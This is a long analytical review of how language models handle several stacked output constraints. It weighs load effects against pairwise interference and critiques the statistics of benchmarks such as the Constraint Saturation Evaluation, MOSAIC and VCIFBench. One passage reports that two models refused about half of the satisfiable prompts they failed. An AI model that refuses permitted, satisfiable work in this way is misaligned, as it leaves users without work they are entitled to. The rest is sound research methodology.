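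Some interactions don't depend on the scale. In one kind, a factor's effect changes direction. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026), a study of genes and environments, gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. A word limit that reduced comma failures in plain text and increased them in bulleted text would be a similar case. In another kind, a factor has an effect in one group and none in the other. A two-parameter software fault is an example, because the second setting makes no difference unless the first has the value needed to trigger the fault. Software testers could therefore count interactions without choosing a scale. The direction of the presence effect within a single pair doesn't depend on the scale either, since a rise from 10% to 30% is a rise on every scale. The choice of scale matters when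 a tester compares the sizes of presence effects or wants to know whether a third constraint makes one worse.

### When the harm runs one way

In the "B harms A" case, B adds 20 percentage points to A's failure rate, while A leaves B's failure rate at 20%. To detect this directed influence, a tester needs two presence effects, B's on A and A's on B. Phi has a single value for the pair, so it can't show the direction.

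Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, propose a directed measure. They generate 11 responses to a prompt and score each constraint from 0 to 1 in every response. Constraint A "interferes with" B if B's average score is lower among the responses that satisfy A than among all the responses. A "enhances" B if it is higher, and has a neutral influence if the difference is negligible. The weight of the influence is the relative drop:

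w(A→B) = (average score of B − average score of B where A passes) / average score of B

For constraints that either pass or fail, this simplifies to

w(A→B) = 1 − P(both pass) / (P(A passes) × P(B passes)).

The weight can show a direction only where scores take intermediate values, as they may for a constraint such as "make the explanation detailed". For pass/fail constraints, it is the same in both directions and is another measure of co-failure, comparing the rate at which both pass with the independence baseline. In "B harms A", the weight is 1 − 0.56/0.56, or zero, so both influences count as neutral. In "shared cause", it is 1 − 0.80/0.64, or −0.25, so each constraint counts as enhancing the other, although neither affects the other.

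This is because every response in the calculation comes from a prompt that already contains both constraints. (A figure caption in the paper uses the term "leave-one-out probabilities", which suggests removing constraints one at a time, but the formula doesn't do this.) Selecting the responses in which A happened to pass is different from adding A to the prompt. Those responses may be shorter than the rest, or may not have been cut off, and B may pass more often for the same reason.

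VanderWeele and Knol make the same distinction with a drug that works better in people with a certain hair colour. Hair colour may be associated with a gene that affects the response to the drug. If so, it helps a doctor predict who will benefit, but dyeing a patient's hair won't change how well the drug works. A tester can avoid this problem more easily than a doctor by choosing at random which prompts include A and comparing B's failure rate with and without A.

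The order of the instructions should also be random. *ConInstruct* found that when constraints conflicted, models were more likely to follow the ones later in the prompt. If A always came after B, a tester might conclude that adding A makes models less likely to follow B, when the cause was B's earlier position.

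## Do models fail because of how many instructions there are, or because of particular pairs?

A model may break a rule that it follows in isolation because there are many other constraints (a load effect) or because a particular other constraint is present (a presence effect). If only the number of constraints matters, a tester can measure each constraint at a few loads and ignore which ones appear together, but if particular pairs cause the failures, the tester has to find those pairs. Vasileva designed a benchmark, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, to distinguish the two effects, and concluded that failures accumulate with the number of constraints and that pairs hardly interfere. The evidence for accumulation is good, but the evidence against interference is much weaker because it rests on phi.

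### One to twelve constraints at a time

The benchmark has 36 types of constraint, from avoiding a word to solving a logic puzzle and giving the answer in a set format. A program can check all of them. Another program draws a random set of one to twelve constraints, rejects the set if it contains a conflict, shuffles the order and adds a topic to write about. Word counts, banned letters and similar details come from the same ranges however many constraints a prompt has, so the individual constraints don't get harder as more are added. Vasileva gave the prompts to 15 models and ran 369,753 checks on their responses.

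At load k, the average per-constraint pass rate closely follows

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1).

In the curve Vasileva fitted to loads of one to eight constraints, each added constraint lowers the per-constraint rate to 92.2% of its previous value. The curve predicted the rates at loads of nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The per-constraint rate is 40.7% at load eight. The all-pass rate falls much faster, from 70.7% at load one to 5.7% at load eight and 1.4% at load twelve.

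| Model | Per-constraint pass rate, load 1 | Per-constraint pass rate, load 8 | Load at which the all-pass rate first drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |

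Seven of the other eight models dropped below 50% with two constraints, and Kimi K2.6 was already below 50% with one. The decline isn't always steady. Claude 4.7 Opus did better with three constraints (84.8%) than with one, and didn't fall below its one-constraint score until it had six.

Adding constraints also affects some constraints more than others. Models always met a required number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so in only 40% of checks across all constraint counts. For avoiding a banned word, the rate fell only from 98% to 90%. Vasileva attributes the difference to some constraints needing tracking throughout the response, while leaving out a word takes one decision. But a paragraph count also depends on the same part of the response as many other constraints, so conflicts with particular constraints might explain some of the difference.

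### Other causes of a smooth decline

Part of the decline comes from limits on output length. Most models could write no more than 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), including any reasoning before the answer. When Vasileva raised the limit for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model kept 87.7% of its pass rate with each added constraint instead of 73.0%, and its all-pass rate stayed above 50% for two more loads. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when its limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. A model that reasons about each constraint probably needs more tokens as constraints are added, so a fixed limit can cause extra failures at high loads even if the constraints are no harder to combine.

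A few bad pairs could also produce a smooth curve. Suppose each constraint always fails alongside three particular partners and is unaffected by the other 32. The more constraints a random prompt contains, the more likely it is to include one of the three. At load eight, the chance that the seven other constraints include none of them is

(28 × 27 × 26) / (35 × 34 × 33) = 50%.

The constraint would then keep 50% of its original pass rate, or 64% with two bad partners. Vasileva's curve falls between these, at 57%. Real failures are unlikely to be this clear-cut, but the example shows that averaging over random prompts can make pair effects look like a load effect.

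A better test of load uses instructions that are unlikely to interfere with each other. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini lists of rules for editing a meaningless text, each replacing one word with another. Following one rule never makes another harder to follow, because each applies to a different word. Over 642,430 replacements, accuracy still fell as the list grew. The model made 95% of replacements correctly with up to about 37 or 38 rules, but with only 18 or 19 when the text contained as many words to replace as possible. So the number of instructions can matter by itself, at least for one older model and a very simple kind of rule.

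### Which failures occur together?

Vasileva calculated phi for 601 of the 630 possible pairs and found a mean of +0.067. More than half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero, and only one was below −0.05. Three pairs stood out:

| Pair of constraints | Phi | What both depend on |
|---|---|---|
| a table; a bulleted list | 0.517 | document format |
| an exact number of sentences; sentences whose first letters spell a word | 0.501 | number of sentences |
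| numbers that add up to a given total; a given count of different numbers | 0.490 | numbers in the text |

A response needs five sentences to spell a five-letter word with their first letters. If the prompt also asks for exactly five sentences and the model writes six, that one mistake breaks both constraints. Vasileva grouped the constraints by which feature of the response they depend on. The average absolute phi was 0.113 for pairs within a group and 0.058 for other pairs.

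Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent and that choosing compatible pairs cannot prevent the sharp drop in the all-pass rate. On this view, the only remedy is to get models to follow each constraint more reliably.

### Checking the arithmetic at load eight

If every check had a 40.7% chance of passing and failures were independent, the all-pass rate at load eight would be 0.407^8, or about 0.08%. The observed rate was 5.7%, roughly 75 times as high. That gap alone doesn't disprove independence within each model, because 40.7% is an average over very different models. GPT-5.5 passed 80.2% of its checks at this load, and 0.802^8 is 17%, which adds more than a percentage point to the 15-model average. Calculating the eighth power for each model separately and then averaging gives an expected all-pass rate of 1.5%.

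Small correlations also add up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. Suppose each constraint passes with probability p and every pair has the same correlation r. In a standard model of this situation, the beta-binomial, the chance that the next constraint passes after j others have passed is

(p(1 − r) + jr) / (1 − r + jr).

With p = 40.7% and r = 0.067, the chance that a model follows a constraint, given that it followed all the earlier ones, rises from 41% for the first constraint to 61% for the eighth. Although a correlation of 0.067 looks negligible, multiplying these eight chances gives a 0.5% chance of following all eight constraints, six times what it would be if they were independent.

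| Assumption | Predicted all-pass rate at load eight |
|---|---|
| one pooled pass rate, independent failures | 0.08% |
| one pooled pass rate, correlation of 0.067 | 0.5% |
| each model's own pass rate, independent failures | 1.5% |
| each model's own pass rate, correlation of 0.067 | 2.7% |
| observed | 5.7% |

Much of the remaining gap may come from responses that failed nearly every check at once, as happened when DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the marks around its answer. It included them in 73% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47%. If every response from Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek at load eight had either passed or failed all its checks, these responses would add 2.8 points to the average, though their true contribution is probably smaller. Refusals have a similar effect. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed.

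Prompts can differ in difficulty too. Suppose a model passes 60% of constraints on half of its prompts and 20% on the other half. Its average is 40%, but with eight constraints per prompt it passes all of them 0.84% of the time, compared with 0.07% if every prompt were equally hard. This effect requires some prompts to be easier as a whole than others, for instance because their constraints allow a very short answer. Mixing easy and hard constraints at random wouldn't produce it.

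The gap also appears within single models. GPT-5.5 passed 85.8% of checks at load six, so if the checks were independent, it would pass all of them 40% of the time. The actual rate was at least 50%, since the rate first fell below 50% at load seven. For Claude 4.7 Opus at load five, the prediction is 33%, and the actual rate was again at least 50%. Typical pairs may be nearly independent, but assuming independence gives poor predictions for whole prompts.

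Vasileva noticed that models beat the independence baseline by 26 points at load one, and that this surplus shrinks to about one point at load twelve. As discussed earlier, a surplus at load one should be impossible, and it appears because the baseline pools rates across loads. Pooling makes the baseline too low at small loads and too high at large ones, so the shrinking is partly an artefact and doesn't show that failures become independent as constraints accumulate.

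### What phi cannot rule out

If adding bullets made "no commas" fail every time, the comma results for prompts with both constraints wouldn't vary, so a tester couldn't calculate phi, although the presence effect might be 90 points. Milder harm can also leave phi at zero, as the earlier "B harms A" example showed. Many pairs can therefore be harmful even when the average phi is low.

Vasileva reports the median phi across models, which also hides differences between them. If a pair had a phi of 0.5 in seven of the 15 models and zero in the other eight, the median would be zero. The median is a reasonable way to describe models in general, but a company that uses one of those seven models needs to know about the pair.

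The analysis also starts at load four, because most pairs appeared in one prompt or none at loads two and three. Vasileva argues that constraints that don't interfere at load four are unlikely to interfere at lower loads. This seems plausible if interference comes from a shortage of capacity, but less so if it comes from two instructions that pull the text in different directions. An interfering pair would also be easiest to detect at low loads, because fewer other things go wrong.

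Vasileva has released the prompts and responses, so other researchers could calculate presence effects directly where a pair appears often enough.

### When both constraints cannot pass

The benchmark also includes 444 prompts with a deliberate conflict. No response to any of them passed every check, which is some evidence that the verifiers weren't accepting impossible answers.

When two constraints conflicted, models were consistent about which one they broke. When a banned letter appeared in a required word, they included the word in 73% to 100% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%. When a prompt required certain numbers but banned digits, they usually obeyed the ban. Adding two to six compatible constraints barely changed the results for the conflict between a banned letter and a required word. Models still included the word in 82% to 89% of cases and avoided the letter in at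 most 4%.

In these prompts, whether the letter ban passes depends strongly on the constraint it is paired with, since it passed 47% of the time on its own. The two constraints contradict each other, so one must fail, but either one could. The ordinary prompts exclude such pairs by design, so their results describe only combinations without the strongest clashes.

When a larger set of constraints couldn't all be met, models tended to break the ones that require exact counting. Across all the impossible prompts, they met 1.1% of exact character counts but obeyed 92.7% of bans on a word. Some of Vasileva's other comparisons are less certain. For example, the finding that models were more likely to drop a ban on a letter than a ranking puzzle whose items all contained that letter is based on only three prompts.

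### Planning, revising and trying again

Vasileva tested three ways to improve compliance, each on three models. Asking a model to plan before writing made almost no difference. With each added constraint, models asked to plan kept 95.2% of their per-constraint pass rate, compared with 94.8% in a control with the same output limit. Two of the three models always produced the plan, so failure to follow the planning instruction doesn't fully explain the result.

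Asking models to check and revise their answers helped weaker ones more. The all-pass rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus.

The retry experiment gives more evidence about why models fail. Vasileva generated five responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them passed every check. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 67% of the time. If a model always succeeds on one prompt in five and never on the others, retries don't help. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, whereas independent attempts would have given 51 to 54. Nearly all the responses were different, but the model often failed the same prompts again.

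So failures depend partly on the particular prompt. The cause might be a single constraint the model can never meet, an awkward topic, or a combination of constraints that reliably fails. The experiment doesn't distinguish these, but a failure that recurs on one prompt is worth investigating as a software tester would, by removing constraints until the failure disappears.

### Does the number still matter in a conversation?

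People often add instructions over several messages. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with four to ten user messages. The part checked by a program has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints stated at different points in the conversation. Only the final response is scored, and it must meet every constraint.

| Constraints in the task | Average per-constraint pass rate | Average all-pass rate |
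|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 37.6% | 12.5% |

Here the all-pass rate falls although individual constraints don't become harder. Vasileva's curve, however, drops from 72% to 61% over the same three loads. The difference may be partly because Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. Tasks with three hard constraints are less likely to pass this filter, so the remaining ones may contain easier constraints, which would hide a load effect.

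The contrast is especially clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose per-constraint rate fell from 90.5% to 71.7% between loads one and three in Vasileva's test but rose from 59.3% to 60.5% in the conversations. The constraints were different, so the two changes aren't directly comparable, but they support the suspicion that missing answer marks caused some of this model's apparent load effect.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether models fail each constraint independently. They predicted each model's success rate by raising its success rate per constraint to the power of the number of constraints. Every model did better than predicted, on average by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 with three. They attribute the difference to tasks in which every constraint is hard to satisfy. In a subset of 1,168 tasks, no model solved 421 and every model solved 46. Like the retry experiment, these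 results indicate that prompts differ in difficulty, but they don't show whether particular combinations of constraints make some prompts hard.

Conversation length had no detectable effect, and constraints from the opening message were followed as often as recent ones. However, ten messages may be too few to reveal forgetting. Kutomanov describes SEQUOR, a benchmark of 50-message conversations in which accuracy fell by more than 11% from beginning to end with one constraint, and by more than 38% with several. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at keeping track of earlier constraints when a task changes, but this is a product description, not a measured pass rate.

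Reasoning before answering raised the all-pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and that of Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%. It also lengthened responses from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them. Since Vasileva found no benefit from planning alone, checking may matter more than planning, although the two experiments used different models.

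### Newer models and longer lists

Newer versions have replaced most of the models Vasileva tested, and current models can follow much longer lists of simple instructions. IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models can write a business report that includes up to 500 given keywords. When given all 500, the best model at the time included only 68%. Voss reports in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that older models lost accuracy beyond 200 to 300 keywords, and that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can handle far more.

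In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules on word counts, required and forbidden words, paragraphs and similar matters. With 80 rules, no model followed every rule in any response, whether the rules appeared as a list, a table or ordinary prose. Independent failures could explain this. If a model followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of responses.

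*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful recent data on the effect of the number of instructions, because its benchmark separates the total number of constraints from the number that apply to the same text. In the benchmark, a model writes a document from an outline, with constraints attached to individual sections, such as writing one section in German. Other prompts, included for comparison, have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole response. The scores are weighted shares of checks passed, and a judge model assesses some of the constraints.

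| Model | Short document, up to 4 constraints per section | Short document, up to 8 per section | Whole response, up to 6 constraints | Whole response, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

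Goldstein and colleagues then looked at sections whose own number of constraints stayed the same while the rest of the document gained more. Across four levels of constraint density, each step up lowered the section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for Claude Fable 5, but by 5.5% for the much weaker GPT-5 nano. This effect of the number of instructions alone has therefore become small in the strongest models.

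The same models did much worse when all the constraints applied to one text, even with fewer constraints in total. This held for all but one model when Goldstein and colleagues compared only prompts with at most ten constraints. Constraints that apply to the same words have more chances to interfere than constraints in separate sections, so the result could reflect pair effects. Contradictions could also explain it, because the program that generated the prompts didn't check each full set for them. A rule such as "write in capitals" may also be harder to keep up over a whole document than over one section.

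## Which combinations of instructions have been found to interfere?

Two kinds of combination interfere in more than one study: a length limit with required content, and layout rules with JSON, a strict format for passing data between programs. Most other reported clashes come from a single model or a single study, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Testing every pair

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* provides the most direct evidence. It tests all 231 pairs of 22 constraints. For each pair, it takes the rate at which both constraints pass and subtracts the rate expected if they passed independently. Fifteen pairs conflict, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". These score −1, which is possible only if each constraint always passes when the other is absent. The expected rate must therefore be based on prompts without the other constraint, so the score includes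 any load effect.

About 12% of the 216 compatible pairs did significantly worse than predicted. The exact share is doubtful because the published confidence interval (4.6% to 11.6%) doesn't contain it. Models never passed the pair that required exactly five bullets and an "Assumptions" section, perhaps because they listed their assumptions as extra bullets. JSON conflicted with more constraints than any other instruction. Some pairs did better than predicted, especially those that asked for named sources, since a required section provides a place for the citations.

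*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) also samples several responses to each pair to estimate how hard two compatible instructions are to follow together. The paper notes that pair scores don't capture how three instructions can be harder to follow than any two of them.

### Correlations in MOSAIC

Purpura and colleagues built a benchmark called MOSAIC from 21 constraints that a business might set, such as short paragraphs or a consistent tone. Each of its 4,000 prompts asks for a text, such as a marketing email, about one of eight products and adds one to 20 constraints. The researchers gave the prompts to seven models and calculated the correlation between the results for each pair of constraints. They list only correlations above 0.2 or below -0.2.

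| Pair of constraints | Correlation |
|---|---|
| readability target; required keywords | −0.28 to −0.34 in five models |
| required keywords; banned keywords | −0.32 to −0.44 in two Llama models and Mixtral |
| short paragraphs; varied sentence length | −0.20 to −0.24 in two Llama models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| short paragraphs; short body | +0.33 to +0.78 in the same four models and Qwen3 |
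| special opening token; JSON | −0.53 in Qwen3, +0.63 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The readability target is a range on the Flesch scale, which gives higher scores to text with short words and short sentences. It is plausible that keywords such as "noise cancellation" and "flexibility" make a text harder to read, but the correlation doesn't show that they do, because the keywords depend on the product and a text about a savings account may be hard to read for other reasons. A presence effect would be better evidence. MOSAIC's prompts spread the constraints evenly enough to calculate one, but Purpura and colleagues don't report it.

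Mixing prompts of different loads also creates positive correlations, just as pooling strong and weak models does, because most constraints fail more often at high loads. A third constraint can also create a positive correlation between two others. If requiring JSON changes how a model breaks up its text, its responses may fail the checks on both paragraph length and paragraph count.

Some of the reported correlations also don't fit the reported failure rates. Qwen3 missed the readability target in 32% of responses and the keywords in 2.4%. If those rates hold when both constraints are present, phi can't be lower than about −0.11, even if the two never fail together, but the reported value is −0.34. The correlations probably use partial scores instead of passes and failures, which could explain the difference. MOSAIC counts a score of 0.5 or above as a pass, so a response with three of five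 keywords passes. Partial scores can't explain the −0.53 for the opening token and JSON, because the token check has none. Qwen3 passed that check in 100.00% of responses, and a result that never varies can't correlate with anything. Purpura and colleagues interpret this value as a structural conflict, but someone should check it against the raw data first.

MOSAIC also measures the effect of a constraint's position in the list. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more often, while Mixtral, Claude and Gemini did better on later ones. The preference for early constraints could be an effect of the number of constraints, because every prompt has a first constraint but only prompts with 20 constraints have a twentieth. A model that does worse with more constraints would therefore seem to favour early positions. The preference for later constraints is more convincing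 because this bias works in the opposite direction.

### Hard alone, or harder in company?

*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested ten video-capable models on 306 instructions about short clips. It compared prompts with at most three constraints to prompts with at least six, to separate constraints that are hard on their own from those that models follow less reliably when others are added.

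| Constraint | Pass rate, up to 3 constraints | Pass rate, 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| closing sentence that follows a given pattern | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| number of sentences | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| comma-separated table (CSV) | 80.0% | 61.4% |
| output language | 87.5% | 73.7% |
| required visual details | 57.2% | 46.7% |
| summary | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| excluded content | 35.0% | 53.3% |

The last two rows are a reason to be cautious about the others. Extra constraints are unlikely to make it easier to leave something out, so the prompts in the two groups probably differ in difficulty. If such differences can raise one pass rate by 18 points, they could also explain much of a 20-point fall. The samples are also small. With ten models, a rate of exactly 90% could come from a single instruction. Even if the falls are real, the table doesn't show which accompanying instruction caused them.

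Xu and colleagues therefore also read the failed responses and looked for recurring clashes between instructions. They don't report how often each clash occurred, but the clashes suggest why particular instructions interfere, and some also appear in other experiments.

### Competition for length

Length limits can interfere with content requirements because meeting either depends on how much a model writes. In VCIFBench, models often exceeded the limit to fit in visual details, causes or required phrases, while others kept to it by leaving some of these out. In ConInstruct too, length was the type of constraint models followed least often, even in prompts without contradictions. However, a judge model checked compliance there, and judge models count poorly.

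*Did You Forget What I Asked?* tested prompts that combined one, two, three or five constraints, drawn from a pool of 11, with up to three school maths problems. With five constraints and no maths, the all-pass rate was 55% for o4-mini, 65% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 95% for Llama 3.3 70B. Adding three maths problems lowered the rate to 32.5% for o4-mini and 75% for Llama but did not change it for DeepSeek. Each figure comes from about 20 prompts, so small differences mean little.

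A separate part of the experiment tested four suspect pairs with 60 prompts each. A word limit with an exact number of bullets was the only pair that did worse than random pairs in all three models. As explained earlier, that comparison doesn't allow for how hard the two constraints are. The published pass rates make a rough correction possible:

| Model | Random pairs, both pass | Word limit and bullets, both pass | Predicted from the two constraints' own pass rates |
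|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 92% | 71% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 58% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 80% | 93% |

The difficulty of the two constraints explains almost the whole gap for o4-mini but very little of it for Llama, where a shortfall of 13 points remains. The predictions are probably somewhat low, because the constraints' own pass rates include prompts with a load of five. A real clash is therefore likely in Llama and possible in the other two models, but it is smaller than the 15 to 22 points the paper reports.

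### A shared output structure

A response can have only one outermost format. If the whole response must be a single JSON object, it can't also follow instructions to put something before or around the text. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* describes one response in which following the JSON instruction broke four others.

JSON can also cause a verifier to miscount paragraphs. It stores a line break inside text as a two-character code, so a program that looks for real line breaks may count one paragraph where the model wrote three. This might explain why the instructions to use JSON and to write a short body of two to three paragraphs are negatively correlated in MOSAIC for Qwen3 (−0.26) and DeepSeek-R1 8B (−0.27).

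The experiment by Jadhav and colleagues is better evidence about JSON because it varies each factor deliberately. The models solved 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of three output formats (free text, JSON, or XML tags around the code), three personas (none, a developer or a senior developer) and three levels of urgency, the most extreme of which described a production outage and a threat of dismissal. The outcome is the share of problems for which the code passes its tests, so the experiment measures whether the instructions made the code less correct, not whether the models followed the format.

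| Model | No constraints | Average interaction with all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.8% | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | −4.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.2% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | +1.3 points |

The persona changed the score by less than two points in all four models, averaged over the other factors. Extreme urgency raised GPT-4o mini's score by 3.6 points. For the same model, the JSON constraint raised the score by 5.5 points when it was the only constraint, but lowered it by 2.7 points on average across all combinations of persona and urgency. Because its effect changes direction, JSON interacts with the other instructions whatever scale is used for the score.

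The largest interaction, −12.2 points, came from combining JSON, a senior persona and moderate urgency in GPT-4o mini. The combination cancelled the gains from JSON and urgency, but the model still solved about as many problems as it did with no constraints (73.2% compared with 73.8%). It solved 79.3% with JSON alone, though the difference between that and the combination was not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

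Two constraints are enough to cause the loss. The published averages imply that GPT-4o mini scored about 75.4% when JSON was combined with one other factor, whereas adding the separate effects predicts 82.2%. It scored 74.4% when JSON was combined with both other factors. Nearly all of the loss therefore appears with pairs of factors, so a pairwise test would have found it.

A simpler explanation for GPT-4o's interactions may be that the instructions help with the same problems. Moderate urgency alone raised its score to 87.8%, and adding XML and a persona left it at 86% to 88%. If the instructions do overlap, their gains can't add up to the 94.5% that the additive model predicted. The limit of 512 tokens per answer could also have cut off some longer responses.

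The reasoning model o3-mini, by contrast, solved only 59.8% of problems with no constraints but about 88% on average with JSON or XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a required format complements the model's hidden reasoning. Alternatively, their program may have failed to find the code in some of o3-mini's free-text answers.

### Habits of style that break exact formats

Some instructions encourage a way of writing that breaks another instruction. In VCIFBench, instructions to use a persona or tone led models to add greetings, labels and introductions. These can make a response more natural, but they break a rule that the response must start or end in an exact way. Similarly, asking the writing assistant for a friendly tone might lead it to add "Let me know if you have questions!" after the required closing phrase.

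The habit that interferes with an instruction can also come from the task. One VCIFBench prompt asked for a neutral description of how a face changed, and models wrote that the man "appears to be happy". Cooking instructions often lacked a required simile or contrast, since recipes are normally direct. Models that avoided a banned word sometimes paraphrased the same content instead, especially when they had to answer in another language.

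Ordinary spelling can interfere in a similar way. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Llama was told to answer a question about ships in all capitals, and it did so except for the word "Binnacle", where it capitalized only the first letter, as in a name. The response failed, though only 14 of its 288 letters were lowercase. The same failure might occur with any unusual noun.

### An early choice that spoils later requirements

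Some VCIFBench prompts contain alternative sets of rules. In one, the model must decide whether a plant in the video is reviving or wilting, and each answer has its own rules. A model that chooses "wilting" when the plant is reviving will follow the wrong rules, so several checks fail together because of one mistake.

To test how robust these choices were, Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the two alternatives in 26 pairs of prompts. Gemini 3 Pro was correct in both orders for 21 pairs, GPT-5.4 for 17, Qwen3-VL-8B for four and MiniCPM-o-4.5 for two. Such failures are one reason weaker models break more constraints at once. When Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.4 failed an instruction, it broke only one constraint in about three quarters of cases. InternVL3.5-8B broke only one in 22% of its failures, and broke 2.9 on average.

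A model can also apply an instruction to the wrong part of a response. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* added a second task to prompts that already had a formatting rule, then classified 187 cases in which a model did the second task correctly but broke the rule. In 55 cases, the model followed the rule in the original task but not in the new one. In 51, it changed to a different structure, for example by writing the three requested bullets and then four more in a calculation. In 44, it wrote the required ending in the middle of the response and then continued. One prompt asked for a rap that finished with "Peace!" and nothing after it, and then for a summary of a news article. When o4-mini ended the rap correctly and added the summary, the verifier marked this as a failure, but many readers would think the rule applied only to the rap. Some of these failures therefore come from ambiguous prompts,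 and stating what each rule covers might prevent them.

### Contradictions that models don't notice

Xu and colleagues wrote 100 video prompts that no response could satisfy. In 70 of them, two constraints conflict. In the other 30, three constraints conflict only in combination, so removing any one makes the rest possible to satisfy. The ten models mentioned the conflict in only 60 of 1,000 responses, and for 65 of the 100 prompts, no model mentioned it.

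On closer reading, 60.5% of 152 well-formed responses satisfied a convenient part of the instruction and ignored or broke the rest. In 23 of the 25 cases with a clear preference, models followed an instruction to include something over a ban. Vasileva's tests showed no such consistent preference. When models don't mention a contradiction, a tester who overlooks it will get normal-looking responses and may record the failure as interference.

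A contradiction doesn't always have an effect. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) studied Claude Code, a program in which a model edits software on its own after reading a file of standing instructions. One rule in the file required every new or changed function to begin with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and varied four features of the files.

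| Feature | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| file length of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| position of the rule, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| one, two or four files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| contradictory rule absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and neither was any of the three interactions McMillan tested (length with position, length with the number of files, and contradiction with position). The data favour "no effect" by about ten to one for file length and nineteen to one for contradiction. For position and the number of files, an effect of up to about six points remains possible.

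The contradictory rule, in a second file, banned all comments inside functions except documentation. Perhaps a specific rule with a stated reason outweighs a general one, but McMillan didn't test other wordings. The result for length suggests that hundreds of lines about other matters needn't interfere with one simple rule. This agrees with the small effect that Goldstein and colleagues found for constraints on other sections of a document.

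Compliance varied far more with the coding task, from 45% to 84%. Within a session, the odds that a function had the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. This pattern varied by task, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis.

### Harm to the task itself

A model can follow every added instruction and still do worse at the task. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* measures this harm by adding "self-evident constraints", usually five per problem, that describe features of the model's own correct answer, such as its length and method.

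Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 96.7% of its correct answers in maths, 92.6% in programming and 85.0% on questions that require several facts. GPT-4.1 mini kept only 50.8% of its correct programming answers, and GLM-Z1-32B kept 38.2%.

Some of this loss comes from the change in wording rather than the constraints, because a model may fail a reworded problem it once solved. As a control, the researchers reworded the maths problems to match the length of the constrained versions. Six models kept 93% to 98% of their correct answers with the longer wording and 87% to 91% with constraints, so the constraints themselves lowered each model's share by about 3 to 8 percentage points. The researchers ran no such control for programming, where the losses were largest. Five of the 200 constraints checked also didn't match the original answer. At that rate, about 12% of prompts with five constraints would contain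 at least one mismatch.

In another test, models had to use between one and 16 keywords while solving maths problems. On average they included more than 94% of the keywords but kept only 84% of their correct answers, and most of the loss came with the first five keywords. The models' attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each earlier word affects the next one, also gave more weight to the words of the constraints in failed responses. The constraints may have distracted the models, but the extra attention could equally have resulted from a solution that had already gone wrong.

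In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, o4-mini's accuracy on single maths problems fell from 93.3% to 85.9% when it had to follow a formatting rule. The paper also reports a much larger drop, from 93% to 27%, but that compares one problem without the rule to three in a row with it. Accuracy with a rule was 53.7% on five problems, twice as high as on three, so the 27% may reflect the particular problems or the scoring more than the rule.

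### Do the same pairs fail in different models?

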